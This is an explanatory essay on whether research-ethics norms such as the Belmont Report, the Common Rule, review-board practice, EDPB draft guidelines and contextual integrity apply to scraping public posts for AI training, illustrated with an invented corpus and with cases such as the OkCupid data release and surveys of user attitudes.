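# Consent for Scraped Public Data: Research Ethics Norms and AI Training

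## Research ethics rules and how a training corpus is made

Researchers who study people through their public posts, such as sociologists reading a forum or health researchers counting symptoms on social media, work under rules about when to ask permission and how to protect people they did not ask. Developers of AI models copy the same kind of post in far larger amounts, usually without asking anyone. They use the posts to build a training corpus, the collection of text, images or other data from which a model learns. They get much of the data by scraping, in which a program called a crawler automatically visits web pages and copies them.

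Whether research ethics rules could also work for AI developers depends partly on the rules and partly on how a training corpus is built. The rules developed around medical experiments in which doctor and patient met in person, whereas developers build a corpus without meeting the people whose data it contains.

### The Belmont principles

The American rules grew out of a scandal in 1972, when newspapers reported that the US Public Health Service had for forty years observed untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a national commission to work out basic ethical rules. According to slides from OHRP, the federal research-protection office, Congress asked the commission to consider, among other things, how to weigh risks against benefits, how to select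 subjects, and what informed consent means in different research settings. In 1978 the commission published the Belmont Report, named after the conference center where its members had met to draft it.

*The Belmont Report* contains three principles, each with a practical duty attached.

In the Belmont Report (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979), respect for persons means treating individuals as autonomous agents and giving extra protection to people with less autonomy, such as children and prisoners. Researchers must therefore obtain informed consent. For example, a researcher who wants to interview members of a support group tells them what the study is for, what it involves and what could go wrong, makes clear that they may refuse or stop, and interviews only those who agree.

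Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. It requires researchers to assess risks and benefits before starting, and to change or drop a study if its benefits do not justify its risks. For the support group, one risk is that a reader could find the member who wrote a published quotation by searching for it online.

Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. Under the matching duty of fair selection, researchers should choose subjects for reasons connected with the problem under study, not because those people are easy to reach or badly placed to object. The commission was thinking of hospital wards and institutions, but people who post in public are among the easiest subjects to reach, so the duty fits scraping rather well.

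Only the first of these duties involves asking people for consent. A researcher with a good reason not to seek consent (a review board can waive it under set conditions) must still weigh the risks and choose subjects fairly. The argument that AI developers could not possibly ask everyone therefore addresses only the first duty.

The US Department of Homeland Security's Menlo Report of 2012 applies the Belmont Report's principles to research on computers and networks, and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. The Menlo Report observes that technology often puts distance between researchers in this field and the people they affect. It also extends respect for persons to people who are affected by a study without being its target, a description that fits many people who appear on scraped pages.

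### The Common Rule and review boards

The three Belmont principles are not law, but the US health department, HHS, describes them as still the basis of its human-subject regulations. The legal duties are in the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), the US federal regulation protecting people who take part in research. It is called the Common Rule because many federal departments and agencies adopted the same text.

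The Common Rule works mainly through committees that review research on people, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before a study begins, the researcher sends the board a plan covering whom the study needs, how to recruit them, what to tell them and where the data will go. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it. Its criteria for approval reflect the Belmont duties. The researcher must keep risks low and reasonable in relation to the benefits, select subjects equitably, and obtain consent unless the board waives it. Where appropriate, the board also checks the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

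These rules apply only if the study involves a human subject as the regulation defines one, roughly a living person with whom the researcher interacts or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Research on public posts may fall outside that definition, even when it is done at a university.

The larger gap for AI is in who has to comply. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and institutions that take the money promise in writing to follow it. Many universities go further by their own policy. The University of Nevada, Reno's *50. Ethical Foundation* (2024), for instance, binds all university and affiliate personnel who conduct or oversee human research to the Belmont principles. The Common Rule does not cover a company that trains a model with its investors' money, though it would cover any study for which the company took a federal grant.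 Drug companies must meet the Food and Drug Administration's review-board requirements for clinical trials, whoever pays for them, but no American regulator has equivalent authority over AI companies' training data. So a doctoral student on a federal grant may have to submit a plan to read two hundred forum posts to a committee, while a company can copy the whole forum without that review.

### From web page to trained model

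Suppose a private AI company collects 1 billion web pages from 5 million sites to train a language model (all figures here are invented). The pages include a public health-support forum, where 10,000 accounts have written 200,000 posts over twenty years. The forum members wrote about their own health, perhaps under usernames, and some wrote long before anyone trained models on such text. The pages also include a politician's website, published to attract attention, and a personal blog whose author writes about named relatives, who published nothing themselves.

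On these invented figures, the average site contributes 200 pages, and the forum makes up one page in 5,000 even if every post has its own page. A committee member who spent one minute on each site would need more than 83,000 hours, or about 42 working years. University ethics review, in which people assess each study individually, is not feasible at that scale, and any version for AI would have to assess categories of site or samples of pages.

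The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on EU data protection law, published a draft called *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which divides the building of a corpus into stages. The stages are choosing the collection criteria, extraction (moving data from the source into storage), cleaning, and structuring and storing. Engineers more often speak of a crawl, text extraction, filtering and the removal of duplicates, followed by training. They use "extraction" to mean pulling readable text out of a page's code, which the EDPB counts as cleaning.

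A crawler starts with a list of addresses, fetches each page and adds the links it finds to its queue. A company can limit the crawl, for example to one language or one set of domains, which the EDPB calls targeted scraping. In untargeted scraping the crawler follows whatever links it finds, so a short list can grow to cover a large part of the internet, and the company may have only a limited idea of whose data it holds. On pages that load more content as the reader scrolls, the crawler imitates a human visitor and waits for it to load. Because threads in the invented forum link to one another, a single outside link could be enough to bring in twenty years of posts. The company or its contractor stores each page whole, including usernames, dates and signature lines, and this creates the first copy of members' words outside the forum.

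Text extraction software strips out menus, advertisements and code and keeps what looks like the main text. Usernames and dates often remain because they are also text on the page, and quotations often remain too. If one user quoted another's post in a reply, the quoted words also appear in the corpus under the replier's name, even if the original author had deleted the post before the crawl.

Developers next use simple rules and small trained classifiers to discard spam, pages in unwanted languages, and text that seems garbled or empty. They can add filters for personal data, but a quality filter alone doesn't screen for private information, so it would keep a careful account of a miscarriage written in full sentences with no advertising around it.

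Software then looks for duplicates. It computes a short fingerprint for each document, or for overlapping runs of words within it, and drops one of any two documents that match closely enough. Developers do this to save computing time and because models are more likely to memorise repeated passages, meaning they store them closely enough to reproduce them. Removing duplicates shrinks the finished corpus but not the raw crawl, which stays in storage until somebody deletes it.

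The company converts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and copies them to the machines that train the model. The model predicts each next token, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. The finished model does not contain a file of forum posts, but it may have memorised some of them. The EDPB notes that developers cannot currently easily delete personal data from a trained model.

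A post from the invented forum could by then exist in its original thread, the raw crawl, the extracted text, the filtered corpus and the tokenised version, with backups of each. Those with access include the crawler's operators, the company's data engineers, staff at any cloud provider that hosts the files, and contractors who check samples. If the company publishes the corpus, anyone can get it. Yet quite possibly none of these people reads the post. This is the clearest difference from a researcher, who reads posts one at a time and knows roughly whose life they describe. Going unread spares the forum member some prying, but it also means that nobody notices a post that should have been left out.

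### EU law and the EDPB's three drafts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and universities alike, regardless of who funds the work. It governs the use of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if that information is public. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so an American developer can be subject to the GDPR even when the Common Rule does not apply.

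The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the EDPB's scraping draft, a contractor that scrapes on a developer's documented instructions may count as a processor, with the developer as controller. Two organisations that settle the purposes and methods together share responsibility. If a developer instead takes a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own part, and the scraper is not responsible for the reuse. This last arrangement is the most awkward for a member of the invented forum, who has to deal with two organisations, neither of them responsible for the whole chain.

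The scraping draft covers private bodies that collect data from outside sources to train generative AI. It doesn't cover public bodies, brokers who scrape datasets only to supply them to others, or companies using data they already hold, such as a social network training on its own members' posts. The GDPR still applies to all three groups.

A university scraping the same billion pages would look instead to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). These cover public and private research, for profit or not, and the label is worth having, because the GDPR gives research some latitude, for instance in how long an organisation may keep data. The EDPB sets out six factors:

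- a methodical approach;
- adherence to ethical standards;
- verifiable and open results;
- independent and qualified researchers;
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute something new to science.

A project with all six is presumed to be scientific research; otherwise the organisation has to argue that it is. The EDPB gives the hypothetical example of an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results. That project would qualify, but a retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases for marketing would not. The company behind the invented corpus would fall somewhere between the two. It could point to its method and qualified staff, but would struggle to make its case without ethical review or published results.

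The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update a 2014 opinion, address when data stop being personal and so fall outside the GDPR. Their most important point for a corpus that changes hands is that the same records may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has the means to identify people.

None of the three EDPB documents was final by early December 2026. The EDPB adopted the research guidelines on 15 April 2026 as a version for public consultation and took comments until 25 June, though its news item on the *118th Plenary meeting* (2026) describes them simply as adopted. It adopted the anonymisation and scraping drafts on 7 July. Comments on both closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) and the EDPB's consultation page.

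The final scraping guidelines would appear in August 2028 if they take as long as the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which deal with the legal ground that AI developers most often invoke for scraping. Those went out for comment in October 2024 and became final on 10 November 2026. Meanwhile the law may change. The EU is revising its digital legislation, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The proposals include a definition of scientific research for the GDPR, so a statutory test may replace the EDPB's six factors before they are final. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomed the idea of a definition in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November but asked for further amendments.

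## Deciding whether the people in the data count as research subjects

Suppose a university team with a federal grant, rather than a company, wanted to build the invented corpus. Before a review board considered consent or harm, the team would have to establish whether the Common Rule covered the project. That depends on a few definitions, and a project can fall outside the rule by not meeting any one of them. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the wording that has applied to new studies since January 2019.

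### Is building a corpus research?

The rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that holds beyond the cases studied. A hospital that counts its missed appointments to fix its own rota is not doing research in this sense, but it would be if it set out to learn whether text reminders reduce missed appointments in hospitals generally.

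A team that trained several models on differently filtered versions of the billion pages, and published which filter worked best, would clearly meet the definition. A company that trains one model to sell can argue that it is designing a product, but part of its work probably meets the definition even if the final training run does not. Developers usually run many small comparisons before a large training run, and these are systematic and often produce findings that apply to other models. The definition includes "research development, testing, and evaluation", and it applies whether or not the organisation regards the work as a research programme.

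The definition does not mention publication, although some boards treat it as a sign that a project needs review. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) quotes guidance in which Loyola University's board tells researchers to ask first whether they will present or publish the data. Under that guidance, a company that kept everything secret would be less likely to need review than one that published, which seems backwards.

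### Are the people in it human subjects?

A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains or uses "identifiable private information" about them. A crawler does not interact with the people who wrote the pages, so the corpus involves human subjects only if it contains identifiable private information.

Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It is also private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it "will not be made public", as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out.

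The politician's website in the invented corpus is easy to classify, because it identifies its owner but contains nothing private. The health forum is harder, because its members describe matters that would be private in a clinic, but they do so on pages anyone can open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* explains how a researcher could argue that nobody can reasonably expect to go unobserved online, since websites log nearly everything. It also describes studies in which ordinary users understood little of this, including one from 2005 in which Hudson and Bruckman found that people in public chatrooms still expected privacy there. The disagreement is over what counts as a reasonable expectation, which the rule does not settle.

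The blogger's relatives have the best claim of anyone in the corpus to count as research subjects. A sister who told the blogger about her divorce could reasonably expect the news to stay in the family, and the blog names her. Some forum members will have died over twenty years, and the rule protects only the living, but the developer has no practical way to tell which members have died.

Usernames hide forum members from a casual reader, but the company might also hold a page from a gaming site where the same username appears beside a real name. One search of its own files would connect the two. Whether that makes the member's identity "readily" ascertainable is open to interpretation. The rule directs federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of identifiable private information within a year and at least every four years after that, but they had not yet done so according to the Stanford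 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which cites work from as late as 2025. Some commentators worry that AI is making it easier to identify the people in supposedly unidentifiable records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

### The exemption for publicly available information

Research that involves human subjects may still be exempt. One exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information provided or collected for another purpose. A study qualifies if the identifiable private information it uses is "publicly available" (45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)(i)). Information can be both because "private" here means that people expect it not to become public. It can still become public, for example if someone leaks it or a relative shares it.

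The blogger's sister, for example, counts as a human subject because she did not expect publication. But she loses protection because her brother's decision to publish, in which she had no say, makes the research exempt.

Together, the definition and the exemption keep the forum project out of review whether or not the posts are private. If the posts are not private, the members are not human subjects, and if they are private, the exemption still applies because the pages are open. A board that wanted to review the project could argue that the forum is not "publicly available", a term the rule doesn't define. That argument would be decent for a forum that requires registration but weak for the invented forum, which anyone can read.

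The exemption for research on publicly available information removes the board's checks as well as the duty to seek consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, a board can waive consent only if it finds that the research poses no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare, and that the study is impracticable without it. Even then, the board still checks risks, selection and confidentiality. The exemption also covers research on children, and research that includes prisoners only incidentally, so an untargeted crawl that included a teenagers' forum would qualify.

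It is less clear who decides whether a study is exempt. Kaushik and colleagues maintain that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt and that a board must certify the exemption. The regulation plainly requires a board's involvement for exemptions conditioned on limited board review, but the public-information exemption has no such condition. Many universities' own policies require someone other than the researcher to sign off.

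### Is the company bound at all?

The company building the invented corpus is outside the Common Rule because no federal agency funds or regulates its research. Being private would not exempt it, because the rule's definition of an institution includes any "public or private entity". Agency heads can also extend the rule to research that their agencies fund or regulate but the rule would not otherwise cover. An agency that paid for a model could therefore require board review of the model's corpus.

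The Congressional Research Service suggests that policymakers may want to consider whether the rule should apply to secondary research that uses identifiable private information to develop AI. HHS appears to be moving in the opposite direction. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the change, reports that the department has given notice of a rule to loosen the current requirements.

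### How boards classify scraping

Boards disagree on how to apply these definitions. Zimmer and Chapman (2020), in *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, surveyed American board members between November 2018 and July 2019 and asked them to predict how their own boards would classify eleven hypothetical studies. The options were not human subjects research, exempt, expedited review (in which the chair or an experienced member can approve the study alone), and full board review.

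In one scenario, researchers scrape public comments from newspaper websites to predict elections. They collect usernames, do not tell the commenters, and break the newspapers' terms of service. The forty people who responded to this scenario split almost evenly across the four answer options. The table shows their answers and the answers for four other studies of public posts.

| Hypothetical study | Answers | Not human subjects research | Exempt | Expedited review | Full board |
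|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape newspaper comments to predict elections, against the site's terms | 40 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Copy newspaper comments by hand to study political views | 44 | 56.8% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Scrape public tweets to predict risky drug use | 45 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Reuse another researcher's de-identified tweets | 46 | 56.5% | 28.3% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
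| Scrape an open health forum and tweets to predict mental health conditions | 41 | 26.8% | 19.5% | 17.1% | 36.6% |

The table's figures for the election study come from the paper itself, which surveyed 77 individuals, not all of whom answered every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives slightly different percentages (28, 18, 21 and 33) and describes the sample as 77 institutions.

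The two newspaper studies use the same kind of comments, yet 13 of 40 people expected full review for one and 2 of 44 for the other. The survey can't isolate the cause because the studies differ in purpose, in method and in whether they break the site's terms. In the election study, respondents cited the terms of service as a key factor in support of opposite classifications, although the rule's definitions do not mention terms of service.

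The health forum study is the closest to the invented corpus. On the reading above, "exempt" seems the natural answer for posts on an open forum, but only eight people chose it. The fifteen who expected full review may have had a good reason, because the rule also covers research that *generates* identifiable private information. A prediction that a particular person has depression is not publicly available, even if her posts are. A developer who trains a language model on the forum makes no such prediction, but one who labelled the members by probable diagnosis would be much closer to the study in the survey.

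These were predictions by a small group, and compliance with the revised rule became compulsory only in January 2019, while the survey was under way. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024) write in *Web Scraping for Research* that boards are more lenient in practice, generally ruling that studies of publicly available data are exempt or are not human subjects research. They know of no systematic study of how boards treat scraping, but anecdotes suggest wide variation between universities. Probably both accounts are right, and boards readily clear studies of ordinary public posts but disagree with one another when the subject is health or the method breaks a site's terms.

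### The EU's six factors

In the EU, a developer has the opposite incentive, to classify its work as research. An American company avoids the Common Rule if its work is not research, but a company subject to the GDPR must follow it either way. If its work does qualify as research, it may keep data longer and refuse some deletion requests that would seriously impair the project. Under the GDPR's preamble, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB says the term still has limits, which its six factors are meant to define.

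Suppose the invented company trains its model in secret and publishes nothing about the corpus or the results. Method would be its strongest factor, because the EDPB accepts a stated objective in place of a hypothesis when research is exploratory. Its engineers would probably count as qualified, because proven experience can substitute for a doctorate. But the same factor requires that researchers be free to choose their questions and publish their findings, and staff on a secret product are not. The model might apply existing knowledge in a novel way, but outsiders could not verify that.

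The company does worse on the other factors, and its case weakens with each one it fails to meet. The EDPB lets developers withhold trade secrets but expects researchers to share results in some form, now or later. Ethical standards include respect for people's autonomy, transparency and oversight, and the company has not gone through review by an ethics committee. It can have a commercial motive if it also aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, but that aim would be hard to demonstrate from an unpublished training run.

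In the EDPB's example, a start-up's bias study with a university would qualify as research, and the start-up remains free to use the findings commercially. It seeks a grant from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. Unlike with the secret training run, independent people examine the study beforehand and anyone can criticise it afterwards.

Building a corpus can count as research if the project it serves does. The draft treats extraction, filtering and curation as ancillary steps, which may qualify if they have a clear scientific objective. A company that used one crawl for both a published bias study and a commercial model would therefore seem to need a separate justification for each use.

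### Texts, people and harm

Some scholars reject the idea that research on posts is research on people. White (2002, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) objected that official discussions of internet research confused human subjects with cultural works. On this view a blog is published writing, and researchers no more need consent to quote it than a critic does to quote a novel. Most boards accept this argument for open blogs. It might seem even stronger for AI training, where the software processes a page as a sequence of tokens and nobody draws conclusions about its author.

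But a forum post about a miscarriage is both a text and a record of something that happened to its author. According to the same entry, McKee and Porter (2009) therefore place studies on a scale from research on texts to research on people, based on how public the setting is, how sensitive the topic is, how much the researcher interacts with people and how vulnerable those people are. Training on the forum involves no interaction, but the topic is sensitive and many members are probably vulnerable. The scale has no rule for weighing these factors against each other.

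Carpenter and Dittrich (2012) proposed a different test for research in which the investigator never deals directly with the people at risk, as often happens in computer security. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, they urge boards to move from reviews driven by informed consent to an analysis of potential harm, and to think in terms of "human harming research" instead of "human subjects research".

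In 2016, a Danish researcher released data scraped from the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, locations, the kind of relationship or sex they wanted and their answers to personal questions. The researcher argued that the data were already public. A review board might have accepted that argument if it asked only whether the information was publicly available, but if it also considered harm, it would have had to think about users whose colleagues or families might look them up.

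A test that counted every kind of harm would lead boards to regulate products in general, because almost any technology can harm someone. The Common Rule avoids this by excluding "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" from the risks boards should consider. Aycock and colleagues (2012), who favour the same shift towards harm, admit that risks and benefits are hard to quantify. For scraping, a narrower test seems workable, limited to harm that reaches particular people through information about them, such as exposure or identification. It would exclude job losses and misuse of the model. It would also distinguish the forum from the politician's website, and a developer could apply it to categories of site without reading every page.

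### Splitting collection from analysis

A project can also fall outside the rule because several organisations share the work. Kaushik and colleagues studied crowdworkers, whom AI researchers hire online for small tasks such as labelling sentences. They distinguish information *about* a worker from information that comes *from* one. Someone who marks the verbs in a sentence supplies information about grammar, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this person is more like a member of the research team than a subject.

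A gap in ethics review can arise when one team collects material from workers, analyses nothing about them and releases it with anonymised worker codes, and another team then uses it to study the workers. Geva and colleagues, for example, used datasets of this kind to train models to predict which worker had written a given document. Each study may escape review, although a single study doing both would have required it.

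Scraping is an imperfect comparison, because a crawler has no contact with the people it copies from, but the work is divided in a similar way. One organisation crawls the web and publishes the files, saying that it is building an archive and has no research question. A university team downloads them and claims the exemption for public information. A company then trains a model on them, and the rule does not bind it. Each can explain why the rules do not apply to its own part, and none has had to consider the health forum. Forum members are also worse off than crowdworkers, who agreed to a task and were paid, and for whom Kaushik and colleagues look to employment law when research ethics does not apply.

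The paper proposes adding the word "releases" to the part of the rule on interaction, so that publishing workers' data would count in the same way as analysing it. That change would not cover scraped pages, because scraping involves no interaction with the people who wrote them. Its other proposal, that boards judge a portfolio of connected studies together, would suit scraped data better. For the invented corpus, a board would treat the crawl, the filtering, the training and any release as one project. But researchers would have to state their questions in advance, and the maker of a general-purpose model can't list everything it will be used for. The field also has little practice in asking boards. Of 703 papers using crowdworkers at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, 14 mentioned board review or an exemption.

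### If the rules let most scraping through

Extending the Common Rule unchanged to AI companies would therefore do little for the people in the invented corpus. The company could claim the exemption for nearly all of its billion pages, so it would not have to ask the forum's members for consent or assess the risks to them. Scholars who use open web pages are often free of these rules too, so it is only partly fair to complain that companies ignore rules scholars have to obey. Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025), in *AoIR Ethics in Action*, observe that this kind of data collection often falls outside "human subjects research", which leaves internet researchers to make most ethical decisions themselves.

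An exemption doesn't show that a project is harmless, since a project can qualify without anyone having examined its risks. Researchers have tried to address this gap with voluntary guidance, which the Association of Internet Researchers has published since 2002. In late 2024 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for comments on whether there should be national guidelines, and received fifty responses. Voluntary norms are the more promising model for AI, but companies have weaker reasons than scholars to follow them. Scholars who ignore the norms may face criticism from journal reviewers and colleagues, but critics have little to examine when a developer keeps its corpus secret.

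Under data protection law, the company can have duties towards the forum's members whether or not they count as research subjects. Where the GDPR applies, it has these duties because it holds personal data about them.

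## Judging what people expected when they posted

How strong those duties are depends partly on what the members could expect to happen to their posts. Under the Common Rule, expectations first determine whether information is private.

### Why "public" and "private" fail online

*Public and Private Behavior*, Colorado College's guidance for its researchers, points out that place is not part of the Common Rule's definition of private information. It treats behaviour as public when a reasonable person in that setting would not expect to go unobserved. Two friends talking quietly on a park bench are in a public place, but they could reasonably be surprised to learn that someone had recorded them.

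Researchers have often compared open web pages with a public park, where they may watch people without asking permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the comparison for some sites but not all. In a park, people can see who is near them, and an observer takes only a few notes. A forum post stays up for years, strangers can find it by searching for a phrase, and a crawler copies every word.

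A page can also be public without its author having chosen that. Someone may have misread the settings on a post meant for a small group, or the platform may have exposed older posts when it changed its design. The Stanford entry gives the example of early newsgroups, whose conversations became searchable by everyone when Google bought the DejaNews archive. Public access today is therefore weak evidence of what an author expected.

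A test with only two answers also treats very different pages alike. The politician's website and the account of a miscarriage on the health forum are equally open, but few people would think a stranger may use them in the same ways.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why people object to some uses of information that is not secret. The theory holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, stresses that sharing is not in itself a loss of privacy. A patient loses no privacy by describing her symptoms to a doctor, but she does if the doctor then tells her employer. The norms may be laws or unwritten understandings, such as the expectation that a friend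 won't repeat what you said about your marriage.

To describe a flow fully, one has to fill in five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the terms of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, such as "in confidence", "with notice" or "required by law".

Consent is only one of the terms on which information can be shared. A taxpayer's return goes to the tax office whether or not she agrees, and most people accept that. Even when a subject does consent, people may still object to the recipient.

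Nissenbaum uses the parameters to answer the argument that "public is public". Other shoppers can see what is in your trolley, but that doesn't entitle a data broker to compile a record of everything you buy. Court records were open to anyone when they were kept on paper in a courthouse, and putting them online changed who reads them and how easily. A street camera films only what passers-by could see, but the people it films can no longer see who is watching.

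For the invented health forum, the comparison looks like this:

| Parameter | A member posts | The company trains on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The member, sometimes a partner or child | The same people |
| Sender | The member | The forum's server, answering a crawler |
| Recipient | Other members, and visitors looking up the same condition | The company, its contractors and possibly the model's users |
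| Type of information | Symptoms, treatments, bereavements | The same |
| Terms of transfer | Mutual support, under moderators who can delete a post | Bulk copying for commercial use, without notice and hard to undo |

When forum posts are used to train a model, the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing all change. Under Nissenbaum's theory, training is therefore a presumptive breach of the forum's norms. It is not necessarily wrong, because always siding with existing norms would rule out useful new practices. Deciding whether it is wrong means weighing the interests of the people affected, then wider ethical and political values, and finally the purposes of the setting.

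The last of these counts most against the company. A patient who fears that her records will be shared may lie to her doctor or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Forum members with the same fear may write less, leaving newcomers with less help. The EDPB's draft on scraping similarly warns that indiscriminate collection may lead people to censor themselves. The purposes of a setting can also favour sharing information in ways its members didn't choose. Nissenbaum accepts that a doctor may pass information to public health officials to contain a disease, and a study of drug side effects using the forum's posts could be fairly defended on similar grounds. The case for training a general-purpose chatbot is weaker, although some future patients would get better answers from it.

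The theory is harder to apply to AI than it appears in the table because its five parameters do not include what the recipient does with the information. The same company could use the forum's posts to train a spam filter or a chatbot that imitates patients. Nissenbaum writes that a colleague, Anupam Datta, has increasingly persuaded her that "use" should be a sixth parameter, and it seems essential for a training corpus.

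The result also depends on the practice chosen for comparison. Search engines have copied open forums for years, and a developer could argue that training continues that practice. The comparison has some merit, though it is imperfect because a search engine sends readers back to the thread, where a moderator can still remove the post. People who start from search engines will see training as a smaller departure than the table indicates. For cases with no obvious precedent, Nissenbaum allows the evaluator to map the information flow and then assess interests, values and purposes directly.

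### The OkCupid release

The Danish researchers who released the OkCupid profiles in 2016 openly justified the release on the grounds that "public is public". Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University, and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær posted the data on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research. Hackett (2016) reported that the profiles also included political leanings and drug use.

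Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, reports that when asked whether the team had anonymised the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." The draft paper accompanying the data made the same defence, adding that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form".

Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar, had heard this argument before, in cases such as a 2008 release of Facebook data on 1,700 college students. Zimmer's *Addressing Conceptual Gaps in Big Data Research Ethics* (2018) answers it with contextual integrity. OkCupid users show their profiles to other people looking for a partner, most of whom have profiles too, and answer the site's questions so that it can suggest matches. The database let anyone, including employers and former partners, sort 70,000 people by their answers without joining the site. Users had not agreed to have their data released in this "more useful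 form."

In a *Wired* article that Disruptive Tech Asia reposted, Zimmer questioned whether the OkCupid profiles had been open to everyone. The data came down within days because OkCupid made a copyright claim, according to Markham's *OKCupid data release fiasco*. Nobody therefore had to decide whether the users had rights over the data too. Kirkegaard told Fortune (2016) that he might republish it with more effort to hide who the users were.

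The OkCupid release is closest to the case of a developer who publishes its corpus, since a company that only trains a model does not publish a table of people. But "already public" is no better a defence for that company, because it covers only one parameter, who could have opened the page.

### What people say about research

Claims about what users expect are easier to assess with evidence from users. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts, whose average age was 32, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018). Just over 60% had not known that researchers sometimes used their tweets. Most thought researchers should ask permission and wrongly believed that not asking would break Twitter's terms of service, the University of Kentucky reported. Yet only 20% were generally uncomfortable with the use of their tweets, according to the radio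 station KUNC.

The questionnaire told people that researchers study tweets and that the people who wrote them usually never find out. It then asked how comfortable they would be in different situations, such as a researcher quoting them or using tweets they had since deleted. The answers depended heavily on the situation. *Together in Public*, a How We Get To Next essay on the study, responds to the claim that "they should have known" by arguing that users picture their own followers reading and have a poor idea of how far their posts travel.

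Fiesler and Proferes recruited their respondents on a crowdwork site, so the sample was not random. Almost all respondents were American, and the figures leave out people with protected accounts, who were less favourable.

Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021), in *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, gave American Facebook users scenarios that varied in their details. According to a summary by Headwaters Economics, comfort changed with the type of researcher, the content, the purpose and whether people were aware of the collection. These factors overlap a good deal with Nissenbaum's parameters, and with "use", which she considered adding. The same team later compared several platforms in *When research is the context*, since Facebook users' attitudes may not hold elsewhere.

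Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin found that people interpret a description of a data practice differently when it omits one of the parameters. This helps in interpreting all such surveys. A question such as "may companies use your public posts?" leaves out the purpose and terms, so each respondent imagines some, and the percentages partly reflect what they imagined.

### What people say about AI training

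The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Meta began to train AI on the public posts of adult European users of Facebook and Instagram, who could object. The best-known recent poll comes from noyb, a privacy campaign group and a party to the dispute, which commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 73% had heard of the plans and 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women).

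Only 40% of Instagram users remembered Meta's in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered its email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. So a sizeable minority of those who had heard of Meta's plans probably learned of them elsewhere, such as from the news.

The poll is useful, but noyb was considering a class action against Meta when it published the results, and its conclusions go beyond the data. It applied a German result to all 274 million users to estimate that about 68 million people in the EU never heard of the change. News coverage may have been quite different elsewhere, and 27% of 274 million is about 74 million, not 68 million. Wanting a use is also a stricter standard than not objecting to it, and some of the other 93% presumably had no strong view.

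In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked the public and people who work on AI whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% against and 31% in favour among 76 academics and industry practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find obtaining permission a burden, and note that faster development can benefit practitioners' careers.

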